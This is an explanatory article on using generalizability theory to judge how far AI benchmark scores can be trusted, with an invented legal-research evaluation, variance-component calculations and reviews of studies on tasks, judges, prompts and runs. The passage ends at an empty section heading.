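# How many judges, tasks and occasions a capability evaluation needs

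## What does a score on an AI test stand for?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, scores its answers and reports a number, which other people use to choose between models or decide whether one is fit for release. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement research, deals with how far they can rely on that number. Psychologists developed it for tests of people, but as Brennan points out in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003), the things tested need not be people.

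Suppose a firm wants to know whether a model can do legal research. It writes 100 short assignments and puts each one to the model once, on a Tuesday, under a single set of instructions. One lawyer marks every answer acceptable or not acceptable. She accepts 71, and the firm reports a score of 71%. People who hear the figure may take any of these claims from it:

| Claim | What someone could swap without much change in the score, if the claim holds |
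|---|---|
| The lawyer accepted 71 of these 100 answers. | Nothing |
| The model would score about 71% if the firm repeated the test. | The run and the day |
| About 71 of the answers are good enough for a lawyer. | The lawyer |
| The model scores about 71% under any sensible instructions. | The wording of the prompt |
| The model can handle about 71% of legal-research assignments. | The assignments |
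| The model is better than the one that scored 66%. | Any of these, for both models |
| The model is good at legal research. | Any of these, and the test must really measure legal research |

Only the first row is a record of what happened. Hardly anyone uses a score only as that record, since a firm that cared only about those 100 answers would already have them and have little use for a percentage.

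The same is true of tests for people. An examiner reads a child's Stanford-Binet intelligence score the same way whichever form of the test the child took, and does not much care who gave it or on which day. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam give this example in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (1965), where they hold that people generalize from even the most fleeting observation as soon as they interpret it. Cronbach and his colleagues wrote in their 1972 book on generalizability theory that the score in hand is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose" (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, *Generalizability Theory*, 1981).

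### Facets and universes

A facet is a condition of testing that could have been different. The tasks are a facet, because the firm could have written a different hundred assignments. The judge is a facet too, because a second lawyer might have drawn the line between acceptable and unacceptable somewhere else. So are the prompt and the harness, which is the software in which the model works during a test. The harness includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task), any tools, such as a search engine, and the agent loop, which feeds the results of each step back to the model so that it can take the next one.

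A score can change between runs and between occasions. A run is one attempt at a task under unchanged settings, and a second run may give a different answer because a model usually picks its words partly by chance. An occasion is a time of testing. Between occasions, the provider may have updated the model, or the lawyer may have grown stricter. Testers can separate runs from occasions with an AI model because they can start it afresh each time. This is hard to do with people, who remember a question they have already seen. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, list the absence of such memory effects among the assumptions behind any retest.

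The models are the object of measurement rather than a facet, because the scores are supposed to show how the models differ. Differences between lawyers or prompts only obscure this. But the choice depends on the test's purpose. Someone who wanted to sort hard assignments from easy ones would make the assignments the object of measurement and the models a facet.

The universe of generalization is all the tasks, judges, prompts and occasions to which someone means a score to apply. A model's universe score is its average over that whole universe. Nobody ever observes this average, and the 71% is an estimate of it. Gleser and colleagues explain the idea with a person on a weighing machine. The reading comes from one moment (11 in the morning), one machine (Dr. King's) and one observer (Nurse Thompson). An investigator who studies how weight changes from hour to hour wants to generalize over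 machines and observers but not over times. Another, who will use the same machine throughout a study, doesn't need to generalize over machines. The same reading may be dependable enough for one investigator but not for the other.

Lee and Harris say that no definition of what counts as repeating a measurement is universally correct, and that the choice of universe rests with the investigator and the intended use of the scores. This is why the theory uses the term "universe score" where older work used "true score". Shavelson and Webb explain that different people may generalize the same measurement to different universes, and that the reliability of the score changes with the universe. A claim that a benchmark is reliable is therefore incomplete until its author states which tasks, judges, prompts and occasions the claim covers.

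The firm can treat each facet as fixed, and limit its claims to the conditions it used, or as random, and let those conditions represent a wider set. If the same lawyer will check the model's work for as long as the firm uses it, her standards are what matter, and the firm can reasonably treat the judge as fixed. Treating the assignments as fixed is harder to justify, because the firm does not expect to get the same 100 again. Fixing a facet makes a score look more dependable but narrows the claim the firm can make.

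Strictly speaking, the 100 assignments should be a random draw from all legal-research assignments, but nobody has a list of those to draw from. Brennan concedes that the assumption of random sampling is "seldom if ever literally true" and defends it as a useful idealization. How useful it is depends on how the firm chose its tasks. If the firm wrote up whichever assignments were easiest to mark, they represent at best other easily marked assignments, and nobody can tell from statistics computed on the 100 what the firm left out.

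### Crossed and nested designs

It also matters whether facets are crossed or nested. Two facets are crossed if every level of one is paired with every level of the other. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, describes a Californian science assessment in which students completed tasks at five stations. Three raters scored every student's work at every station, so tasks and raters were crossed with each other and with the students. In other programmes each task has its own raters, and the raters are then nested within the tasks. Parts of a task can be nested as well. In the revolver test for soldiers that Shavelson (1991) describes in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, putting a cartridge into each chamber is a step only in loading the weapon, so that step is nested in the loading task. A marking scheme written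 for one legal assignment is nested in that assignment in the same way.

Nesting saves work, but it can make the results ambiguous. Suppose the firm tests three models and has a different lawyer mark each one. If the first model scores highest, it may be the best of the three or it may have had the most lenient lawyer, and the firm cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. With a crossed design, in which each lawyer marks all three models, the firm could see which lawyers are strict in general and whether any lawyer is unusually hard on one model. Unusual strictness toward one model would be an interaction, which is variation that arises because a facet affects some models differently from others.

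A lawyer who is equally strict with everyone lowers all the scores but doesn't change the ranking, so it remains true that the model beats the rival that scored 66%. But a claim about the level of the model's score may no longer hold. If the firm had set a pass mark of 70%, a slightly stricter lawyer would have failed the model. Shavelson gives the example of the written test for a driver's license, where a candidate passes or fails on the number of wrong answers, regardless of how others did. An interaction, unlike general strictness, can reverse the ranking.

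### G-studies and D-studies

To find out how much each facet matters, a tester runs a generalizability study, or G-study. The tester deliberately varies the conditions and estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variation in scores that come from each facet and each combination of facets. The firm's Tuesday test can't provide these estimates because it had only one lawyer, one prompt and one run, and a facet with a single level shows no variation. The firm therefore can't tell from the 71% how much a second lawyer would have changed it. A G-study might put six models through the 100 assignments three times each under two prompts, with three lawyers marking everything. Each lawyer would have to mark 3,600 answers, for a total of 10,800 marks.

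The decision study, or D-study, comes afterwards and is mostly arithmetic. The tester uses the variance components to predict how reliable a planned test would be, for instance one with 300 assignments and a single lawyer, before anyone pays for it. Different people often do the two studies. Gleser and colleagues, who used "decision study" to mean the later collection of scores on which somebody acts, gave the example of college admissions. The published reliability figures for an aptitude test come from a G-study, and admissions staff use them to judge how accurate their own applicants' scores are. Lee and Harris generally prefer a crossed design for the G-study if the universe is crossed. A tester can use crossed data to work out how a nested test would perform, but not the reverse.

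### Where the theory came from

Classical test theory, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work of 1904, treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. Test specialists knew that error had several sources, but they studied each source in a separate experiment. They could give people two versions of a test on the same day, and the correlation between the scores would reflect the choice of questions. Or they could give the same version twice, some time apart, and the correlation would reflect the change of occasion. Both correlations were called reliability, though they could differ.

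Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of generalizability*, recast the subject as a question of how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations. That article covered universes with one facet. The 1965 paper extended the theory to several facets at once, and the 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, gave it its full form. According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers date the theory from that book, though its beginnings could be traced to the 1920s. Its main statistical tool, analysis of variance, is a method of dividing the variation in a set of numbers among its sources. Ronald Fisher and others had developed the method, and several researchers had applied it to tests before 1955. Brennan nevertheless thinks it misleading to describe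 generalizability theory as analysis of variance applied to tests. The theory is not concerned with testing hypotheses, and he regards the framework of studies and universes as its most important feature.

Shavelson's revolver test, which uses made-up data, illustrates what a single error term can hide. Five soldiers load the weapon, clear a stoppage and unload it, on two occasions and at two stations, while four judges time them. The classical coefficient for consistency across the three tasks is 0.99, but it is calculated from times already averaged over judges and occasions, which hides any disagreement among them. When Shavelson splits the variation by source, the real differences between soldiers have a variance of 14.10, compared with 8.75 for the judges' disagreements about particular soldiers and 9.55 for changes in the soldiers' relative speed between the two occasions. Someone who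 relied on the 0.99 to plan a test with one judge on one day would be badly misled.

### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether a score would recur under other conditions that the tester would have accepted just as readily. In *Test Reliability*, Livingston (2018) defines it as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of a test and the raters who score the answers. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the score measures what people claim it measures. The claim in the last row of the table, "good at legal research", needs both.

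A score can be consistent but wrong. If the firm's marking guide relies on a repealed statute for ten of the assignments, a model that knows the current law will lose the same ten points on every run and with every lawyer who follows the guide. If the firm took its assignments from a published casebook whose model answers were in the training data, the 71% might recur under any prompt and on any day but reflect little more than memory of the casebook. Lee and Harris give the example of a mathematics test on which verbal skill affects the scores. Such influences threaten validity, but reliability estimates under classical or generalizability theory rarely take them into account. In their discussion of item response theory, another family of test models, Lee and Harris explain that if a reliability coefficient includes bias that varies between test takers, the bias should count as true-score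 variance, which raises the coefficient.

Whether a fault shows up as unreliability depends partly on the universe. Suppose many lawyers overrate long, confident answers. If every lawyer in the firm's universe does this, they will agree and no G-study will detect the bias. If the universe also contains lawyers who don't, the bias appears as disagreement between judges, and a study with enough judges can measure it. A broad universe can therefore reveal some faults of validity, but it would not reveal the repealed statute as long as everyone marked from the same guide.

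A score must be reliable to support the claim that the model is good at legal research, but reliability alone cannot establish that claim. If a second, equally qualified lawyer would have accepted only 55 of the same 100 answers, the firm does not yet know how many were good enough, let alone how the model would do on the next hundred.

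## How is the unreliability of a score measured?

Suppose the firm runs a small G-study in which six models each do the same 100 assignments once and three lawyers independently mark every answer from 0 to 5, giving 1,800 marks. (The firm and its numbers are invented.) Marks out of 5 are easier to start with than accept-or-reject decisions because the standard method treats scores as ordinary quantities to add and average.

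### One mark as a sum of effects

Let $X_{ptj}$ be the mark that model $p$ receives on task $t$ from judge $j$. (The $p$ stood for "person" in the older literature.) Generalizability theory writes this mark as an overall average, $\mu$, plus seven effects:

$$X_{ptj} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_t + \nu_j + \nu_{pt} + \nu_{pj} + \nu_{tj} + \nu_{ptj,e}$$

Suppose the average of all marks is 3.2. This model usually scores 0.2 above average, models usually score 0.3 below average on this task, and this judge usually marks 0.1 below average. Those three effects predict a mark of 3.0. If the judge gave a 4, the extra point must come from the other four effects. The model may be unusually good at this kind of task, the judge may like the way this model writes, the judge may be more generous on this task than on others, and some of the extra point may be luck.

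Nobody could confidently divide a single mark into these effects, but with 1,800 marks the firm can estimate how much each kind of effect varies. The theory assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of a single mark.

| Variance component | What it reflects | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model, $\sigma^2_p$ | Some models are better than others on average | 0.040 |
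| Task, $\sigma^2_t$ | Some tasks are harder for every model | 0.060 |
| Judge, $\sigma^2_j$ | Some judges are stricter with everyone | 0.015 |
| Model-by-task, $\sigma^2_{pt}$ | A task suits some models more than others | 0.120 |
| Model-by-judge, $\sigma^2_{pj}$ | A judge favours or penalizes particular models | 0.010 |
| Task-by-judge, $\sigma^2_{tj}$ | A judge is stricter on some tasks, whichever model did them | 0.010 |
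| Residual, $\sigma^2_{ptj,e}$ | The three-way interaction, together with chance | 0.080 |
| Total | | 0.335 |

These values are in squared points. Taking square roots gives a standard deviation of 0.2 points for real differences between models and 0.58 points for single marks. One mark is therefore very weak evidence of which model is better.

Shavelson and Webb report a real study with the same seven components. Two interviewers separately interviewed each of 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. The variance between survivors was 1.84. The survivor-by-interviewer component was almost as large, at 1.82, while the survivor-by-rater component was only 0.27. A better measure would therefore have required more interviewers, because extra raters would have helped little.

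### From marks to variance components

The firm can't read these components directly from its table. The six models' average marks would differ somewhat even if the models were equally good, because some tasks happen to suit a particular model and some judges happen to favour it. The spread of the averages therefore exaggerates the real differences, and the firm has to subtract the excess.

Analysis of variance does this with mean squares. The mean square for models is the sum of the squared distances between each model's average and the overall average, multiplied by the number of marks behind each average (300) and divided by one less than the number of models (5). With $n_t$ tasks and $n_j$ judges, its expected value is

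$$E(MS_p) = \sigma^2_{ptj,e} + n_j\,\sigma^2_{pt} + n_t\,\sigma^2_{pj} + n_t n_j\,\sigma^2_p$$

The other mean squares have similar formulas with fewer terms. The analyst sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the components:

| Source | Mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 13.44 | (13.44 − 0.44 − 1.08 + 0.08) / 300 = 0.040 |
| Task | 1.58 | (1.58 − 0.44 − 0.14 + 0.08) / 18 = 0.060 |
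| Judge | 10.14 | (10.14 − 1.08 − 0.14 + 0.08) / 600 = 0.015 |
| Model-by-task | 0.44 | (0.44 − 0.08) / 3 = 0.120 |
| Model-by-judge | 1.08 | (1.08 − 0.08) / 100 = 0.010 |
| Task-by-judge | 0.14 | (0.14 − 0.08) / 6 = 0.010 |
| Residual | 0.08 | 0.080 |

In the first row, the model-by-task and model-by-judge mean squares each contain the residual, so subtracting both removes it twice, and the analyst adds it back once. The divisor is always the number of marks in each average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, says that of the available methods, this one needs the fewest resources and is also the crudest.

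The calculation needs a full table of results, which AI leaderboards seldom have. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks on which models use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The leaderboard for one of them, CORE-Bench Hard, had 34 models and three harnesses but results for only 56 of the 102 possible pairs. When results are missing, there is no longer a single way to divide the sum of squares among the effects, so the estimates can depend on which effects the analyst adjusts for.

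Most analysts now avoid the problem by using restricted maximum likelihood (REML) to fit a mixed model, a regression in which some effects are random draws from a wider set. REML uses whatever cells exist to find the variance components that make the observed marks most probable. "Restricted" refers to a correction for having estimated the averages from the same data. Without it, the variances would tend to come out too small.

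In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) compared the two methods on 7,200 simulated ratings. Their estimates agreed to three decimals on the full table, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no REML estimate by more than 0.001. Gaps that aren't random are harder to handle. A real evaluation may lose the longest answers, or the ones that a judge's software could not read, and the remaining scores may then be misleading. REML also can't separate the effects of the models from those of the harnesses if half the models ran only in one harness and the other half only in another.

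### Interaction or luck?

Each model did each assignment once. Suppose a model did badly on a question about maritime liens, and all three lawyers gave it a low mark. The model may be weak on maritime liens, or it may have had an unlucky run. Either would lower all three marks, so the model-by-task component of 0.120 combines real interaction and run-to-run luck in unknown proportions. More judges wouldn't help separate the two, because they would all mark the same answer.

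The problem is worse when tasks are scored with an answer key, because each model then has a single 0 or 1 for each task. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains that these scores alone can't distinguish a model's particular strength at a task from a lucky guess, so repeated runs are needed to tell them apart.

If the firm plans to keep doing one run per task, it doesn't need to separate real interaction from luck, because adding new tasks averages out both. The split matters if the firm is considering more runs per task. If 0.100 of the component is real interaction and 0.020 is luck, five runs per task reduce the total only from 0.120 to 0.104. If 0.020 is real interaction and 0.100 is luck, they reduce it to 0.040.

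NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, gives a real example of the split. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The averages don't show that the scores varied for different reasons. The models answered each table question fairly consistently, but did much better on some than on others. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

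The repeated runs also have to be new ones. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had AI judges score the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, because the software between the researcher and the judges had stored the first reply and resent it. This would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

### Relative and absolute error

Before the firm can use the components in a D-study, it must decide what it will do with the scores.

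If it only wants to rank models that all do the same tasks for the same judges, task difficulty cancels, and so does strictness, whether a judge is strict in general or only on particular tasks. What remains is the relative error, which comes from the components that involve the model:

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ptj,e}}{n_t n_j}$$

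If the level of the score matters, as it does with a pass mark, nothing cancels. The absolute error therefore has three more terms:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tj}}{n_t n_j}$$

Each error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, uses the relative error, and the dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, uses the absolute error:

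$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

Both run from 0 to 1. For a single mark from one judge on one task, the example gives a generalizability coefficient of only 0.16. Suppose the firm can afford 200 ratings per model:

| Tasks | Judges | Relative error variance | Generalizability | Absolute error variance | Dependability |
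|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.0110 | 0.78 | 0.0264 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.0066 | 0.86 | 0.0148 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.0053 | 0.88 | 0.0103 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0074 | 0.84 | 0.0120 | 0.77 |

Of these four designs, 50 tasks and four judges is the best on both counts, although the comparison ignores what each task and judge costs. Four judges beat one even though the model-by-judge component is only a twelfth of the model-by-task component. With 200 tasks and one judge, the model-by-task component is divided by 200, but the model-by-judge component isn't reduced at all. Even with unlimited tasks, a test with one judge can't exceed 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.010), or 0.80. Anand points out that this ceiling follows from the standard formulas, and that evaluators still tend to respond to noisy results by adding tasks.

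The task and judge terms cancel from a ranking only if the models share the same tasks and judges, as Hardy and colleagues stress in their analysis of leaderboards. If each model had its own 50 tasks and four judges, the full absolute error would apply to the ranking, and the ranking's coefficient would be 0.80 rather than 0.88.

### What the coefficients depend on

The share of variance that comes from the tasks or the judges depends on whether we are considering a single mark, the absolute error or the relative error. In the example, judges' general strictness accounts for 4% of the variance of a single mark. With 50 tasks and four judges, it accounts for 36% of the absolute error, because the score averages over so few judges, and for none of the relative error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that differences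 between questions within a subject made up 72% of the error variance in average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. That figure is for the error in the score itself, so it includes differences in question difficulty, which would cancel out in a comparison between models that had answered the same questions.

The names of the coefficients can mislead as well. The basic coefficient in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, for models and tasks alone, is

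$$\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_t + \sigma^2_{pt}}$$

The chapter calls it a generalizability coefficient, but by the usual convention it is a dependability coefficient, because its denominator includes task difficulty. The chapter later uses the same name for a formula that leaves out task difficulty. For a single task, using the firm's model and task components, the first formula gives 0.18 and the second, without judges, gives 0.25. Anyone comparing published coefficients should check the denominators first.

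Treating a facet as fixed also changes the coefficient. If the firm treats its one lawyer as a fixed judge, the model-by-judge component moves from the error to the universe score, and the coefficient for 200 tasks and one judge rises from 0.78 to 0.98.

The models in the study matter too, because the coefficient compares error with the differences between them. If the firm tested only close rivals, with a model variance of 0.010 instead of 0.040, the coefficient for 50 tasks and four judges would fall from 0.88 to 0.65 with no change in the size of the error. For this reason it helps to report the error in points as well. Anand uses the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two models that counts as more than noise at the usual 95% level:

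$$1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2(\delta)}$$

This comes to 0.20 points for 50 tasks and four judges, and 0.29 points for 200 tasks and one judge. The second test is noticeably less precise, although both use 200 ratings.

These errors can be much larger than the usual error bar, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. That formula doesn't account for a judge who is strict on every task. With 200 tasks and one judge, the firm would calculate a standard error of about 0.04 points for a model's average, but the absolute error has a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The firm's numbers are invented, but Messing found a gap in two real applications, which rated safety and political ideology. Conventional standard errors there were 53 to 70% smaller than those that also counted variation from choices such as the judge and the prompt.

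### How well can anyone know the components?

The components are themselves estimates, and some of them are poor. Shavelson and Webb call their estimation the Achilles heel of the theory. If the effects follow normal distributions, the sampling variance of an estimated component is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma^2) = \frac{2}{c^2}\sum_q \frac{[E(MS_q)]^2}{df_q}$$

where $c$ is the divisor from the table of mean squares, the sum covers the mean squares in that row's calculation, and $df_q$ is the number of independent comparisons behind each one. For the firm's study, the formula gives these standard errors:

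| Component | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.080 | 0.004 |
| Model-by-task | 0.120 | 0.009 |
| Model-by-judge | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Judge | 0.015 | 0.017 |

The firm has 1,800 marks, but for some purposes the sample sizes that matter are its six models and three judges. The judge component could easily be near zero or twice the estimate. Shifting the model-by-judge component by one standard error in either direction changes the ceiling for a single judge from 0.80 to 0.89 or 0.73, which could decide whether the firm hires a second lawyer.

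In Smith's simulations from the 1970s, which Shavelson and Webb review, estimates of the real differences between people had large errors unless the study had at least 800 observations. Stable estimates for a facet required at least eight levels of it. Smith proposed running several small studies, each with many levels of one or two facets, instead of one large study. Shavelson and Webb doubted that the small studies together would cover the universe of conditions that the decision maker cares about.

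Kishore shows how imprecise a variance estimate can be with fewer levels. In his simulation, three AI judges scored answers from 0 to 5, and the estimated variance in their strictness was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. He suggests using six to ten prompt wordings, which take little effort to write. Usable AI judges are harder to find, so he advises researchers to report the intervals, consider Bayesian estimates, or treat the judge facet as fixed and limit their claims to the judges they used.

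Error components are usually easier to estimate precisely than the real differences between models. Anand tested 42 systems, far more than most evaluators can, but the interval for the variance between systems was still wider than the estimate itself. The interval for the minimum detectable difference extended only about 7% either side of its estimate. A coefficient of 0.88 from six models is therefore less trustworthy than a finding that gaps below 0.20 points are within the noise.

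Variance estimates can also be negative, although a true variance can't be. If judges have no real favourites among the models, the model-by-judge mean square will fall below the residual mean square about half the time, and subtracting the residual then gives a negative estimate. Cronbach and his colleagues proposed replacing such estimates with zero, and researchers still do so, for instance in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring. This biases the estimates upward, because it raises the negative ones without lowering those that are too high. A negative estimate may also be a sign that the assumed structure of effects is wrong, and replacing it with zero hides that sign.

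### Right-or-wrong scores and other statistical models

Most AI benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, and the linear method fits such scores less well. Suppose one model is slightly better than another at everything. They might succeed 62% and 50% of the time on a task of medium difficulty, and 97% and 95% of the time on an easy one. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 2 because success rates can't exceed 100%. A linear analysis would record this as a model-by-task interaction, as though the medium task particularly suited the better model. Chance also affects the scores by different amounts, since a model that succeeds half the time is far less predictable than one that nearly always succeeds.

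A related problem with marks out of 5 is that the step from 2 to 3 may be smaller than the step from 4 to 5. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, ignoring this is usually defensible when the scale has at least five fairly evenly spaced categories. Several other statistical methods address these problems.

| Method | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic mixed model | The same components, estimated from right-or-wrong scores | The components are no longer in points or percentages |
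| Item response theory | An ability for each model and a difficulty for each task | Basic versions leave out judges and other facets |
| Many-facet Rasch model | A strictness estimate for each judge, and scores corrected for it | It doesn't directly predict the reliability of a new design |
| Ordinal threshold model | Unequal steps between marks | It takes more work to fit and to turn into a reliability figure |
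| Hierarchical Bayesian model | A range of plausible values for every component, even from small samples | The results depend partly on the analyst's prior assumptions |

A logistic mixed model adds effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. On that scale, the two models in the example are about the same distance apart on both tasks, so the spurious interaction disappears. However, a reliability coefficient may now refer to differences in log-odds, while the leaderboard still shows percentages.

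Changing the scale doesn't always change the practical conclusion. When Messing refitted the MMLU data this way, the share for differences between questions went from 72% to 71%, and the share for prompt wording rose from 3% to only 6%. Hardy and colleagues warn that the linear approximation is most misleading when nearly all scores are very low or very high, which is common on benchmarks that are too hard or too easy for the models.

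NIST applied logistic-type mixed models to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The estimates of "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, were close to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, though the method provides some ways to check them. NIST distinguishes generalized accuracy from "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the particular questions in the benchmark. In the theory's terms, generalized accuracy treats tasks as random, while benchmark accuracy treats them as fixed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models appeared to differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

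Item response theory focuses more on individual models and tasks than on how much they vary. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the log-odds that a model succeeds on a task equal the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Richer versions allow some tasks to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, which explains part of what a G-study would count as model-by-task interaction. They can also show that a test is precise for some levels of ability and imprecise for others, whereas a generalizability coefficient is a single figure for the whole group.

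Many-facet Rasch models add a term for the strictness of each judge. If different judges marked different AI models but overlapped enough for comparison, a Rasch model can correct the scores of the AI models that had strict judges. Kishore notes that language testers have long combined the two approaches, using generalizability theory to plan a test and Rasch models to find individual judges whose marking is out of step with the others. He also warns that judges who are almost perfectly consistent, as AI judges can be, fit Rasch models badly, because these models predict some random variation.

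Bayesian estimation can be combined with any of these methods. The analyst states in advance which values of each component are plausible, and the data then narrow the range. Variance estimates can't be negative, and the uncertainty about the components carries through to the final result. Hardy and colleagues use a Bayesian, logistic form of the many-facet Rasch model. They recompute the reliability coefficient for every plausible set of components, which gives a range instead of the single figure the standard method produces.

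In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer software for hierarchical Bayesian models, which let related groups of scores inform each other. The estimate for a group with little data moves toward the average of the others. They recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional formulas are unreliable. Their institute, UK AISI, also proposes Bayesian models that score AI models and assess the AI judges in a single analysis.

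In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score only because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores and has a much wider interval. They accept that averaging each domain first might also fix the imbalance, but argue that it would not give a reliable standard error.

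The interval in this example can also depend heavily on the prior. With only two domains, the data contain little information about how much performance varies between domains. For one of the terms that describe this variation, the prior puts half its weight on standard deviations below 0.07 log-odds, while the two observed scores are about 1.8 log-odds apart. An analyst who expected larger differences could get a noticeably different interval from the same 8,025 answers.

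## How much depends on which tasks are chosen?

In tests of people, the choice of tasks usually matters more than the choice of judge. Researchers learned this around 1990, when several American states were trying practical exercises in place of multiple-choice tests. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed five sets of results and found that the same person often did well on one task and badly on the next. Trained judges agreed closely, despite early worries that they would mark such complex work inconsistently.

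Three of the five analyses came from schools. In the science study, children worked out which paper towel held the most water and what surroundings sow bugs prefer. In the mathematics study, one task was to describe a green rectangle so that a friend on the telephone could draw it. The third was the Californian science assessment with five stations. The other two analyses were of military jobs. Navy machinist's mates worked in a ship's engine room, and Marine riflemen did tasks such as setting up a helicopter landing zone. All five analyses crossed people, tasks and judges.

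| Study | People | Tasks | Person-by-task share of variance | Generalizability with one task and one judge | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | about 50 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 3 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 5 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy | 26 | 11 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps | 150 | 35 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The shares are of the variance in a single mark, and they include luck on the day as well as lasting differences in what people are good at. Judges' general strictness and their leanings toward particular people or tasks contributed almost nothing, so Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained judge might be enough. But their judges had clear instructions, and the military examiners only marked each step of a task right or wrong, which leaves little room for disagreement.

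The last column follows almost entirely from the one before it. If $r_1$ is the coefficient for one task and extra tasks reduce all of the error, the number of tasks needed for a coefficient of 0.80 is

$$n = \frac{0.80}{1-0.80}\times\frac{1-r_1}{r_1}$$

For the science study, the formula gives 4 × 0.85 / 0.15, or about 23 tasks. For the Marines, it gives 29, compared with the published 35. Even a small amount of variance from judges could explain the gap, because adding tasks doesn't reduce that variance.

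The science estimate rests on only two tasks, so the exact figure of 82% deserves little weight. The Marine Corps study used 35 tasks, which makes it much better evidence about the effect of task choice, and it supports the same conclusion.

Supporters of the new tests replied that the researchers had defined the subject too broadly, but the Californian tasks fitted the state's own science curriculum and still showed large task effects. Supporters also argued that the tasks were not similar enough to each other. Shavelson and colleagues answered that making tasks more alike might make them less representative of the subject, and might not reduce the task effects much. In one science task, children had to work out which electrical parts were hidden in each of six boxes, and those who succeeded with one box often failed with another.

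The form of a task mattered too. When 186 children did two of the science tasks in four forms, they averaged 3.90 points out of 6 on computer simulations but only 1.85 on short written questions. The average correlation between forms was 0.42.

Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, studied much longer tasks, each of which took pupils one to three hours. Judges marked them on a four-point scale, and the project wanted to know whether each pupil had reached a fixed standard. Linn and colleagues estimated from analyses of pairs of tasks that it would take 9 to 17 tasks to narrow the 95% interval for a pupil's score to a width of one point. That means at least 9 to 17 hours of testing per pupil, and the interval would still cover a third of the scale.

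Extra judges were a poor substitute for extra tasks. For one group of tasks, the project would have needed 13 tasks with one judge or 11 with two. The second judge would have saved two tasks but raised the number of marks from 13 to 22.

The project also tried sets of four short questions that filled an hour. Four such sets were enough for a coefficient of 0.80, whereas even the best group of long tasks needed eight tasks. A pupil's result on a short set also tended to predict performance on a long task better than another long task did, though only about 50 pupils took each combination. The short sets did better because their scores differed more from pupil to pupil. Their errors in points were about the same size as those of the long tasks, and a one-point interval would still have taken 9 to 12 short sets.

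### Question difficulty on MMLU

MMLU has an answer key, so no judge affects its scores. Messing gave 200 of its questions to three models, using four prompt wordings, three settings for how randomly the models pick their words, and eight runs of each combination. Differences between questions within a subject made up 72% of the error variance in average accuracy, question-by-model interaction made up 10.5%, and differences between subjects made up 8%.

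Unlike question difficulty, the interaction can change the ranking of the models. Its share looks small partly because Messing averages over three models, which divides the interaction by three. Without that division, the interaction for a single model is 31.5, a little under half the 72 for question difficulty within subjects.

When schools rather than pupils are being measured, ranking them can take far fewer tasks than measuring their level of achievement. From the Californian data, Shavelson and colleagues estimated that five tasks, with 100 pupils per school, would rank the schools with a coefficient of 0.80, but that measuring each school's level equally well would take 12.

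### These tasks or all such tasks?

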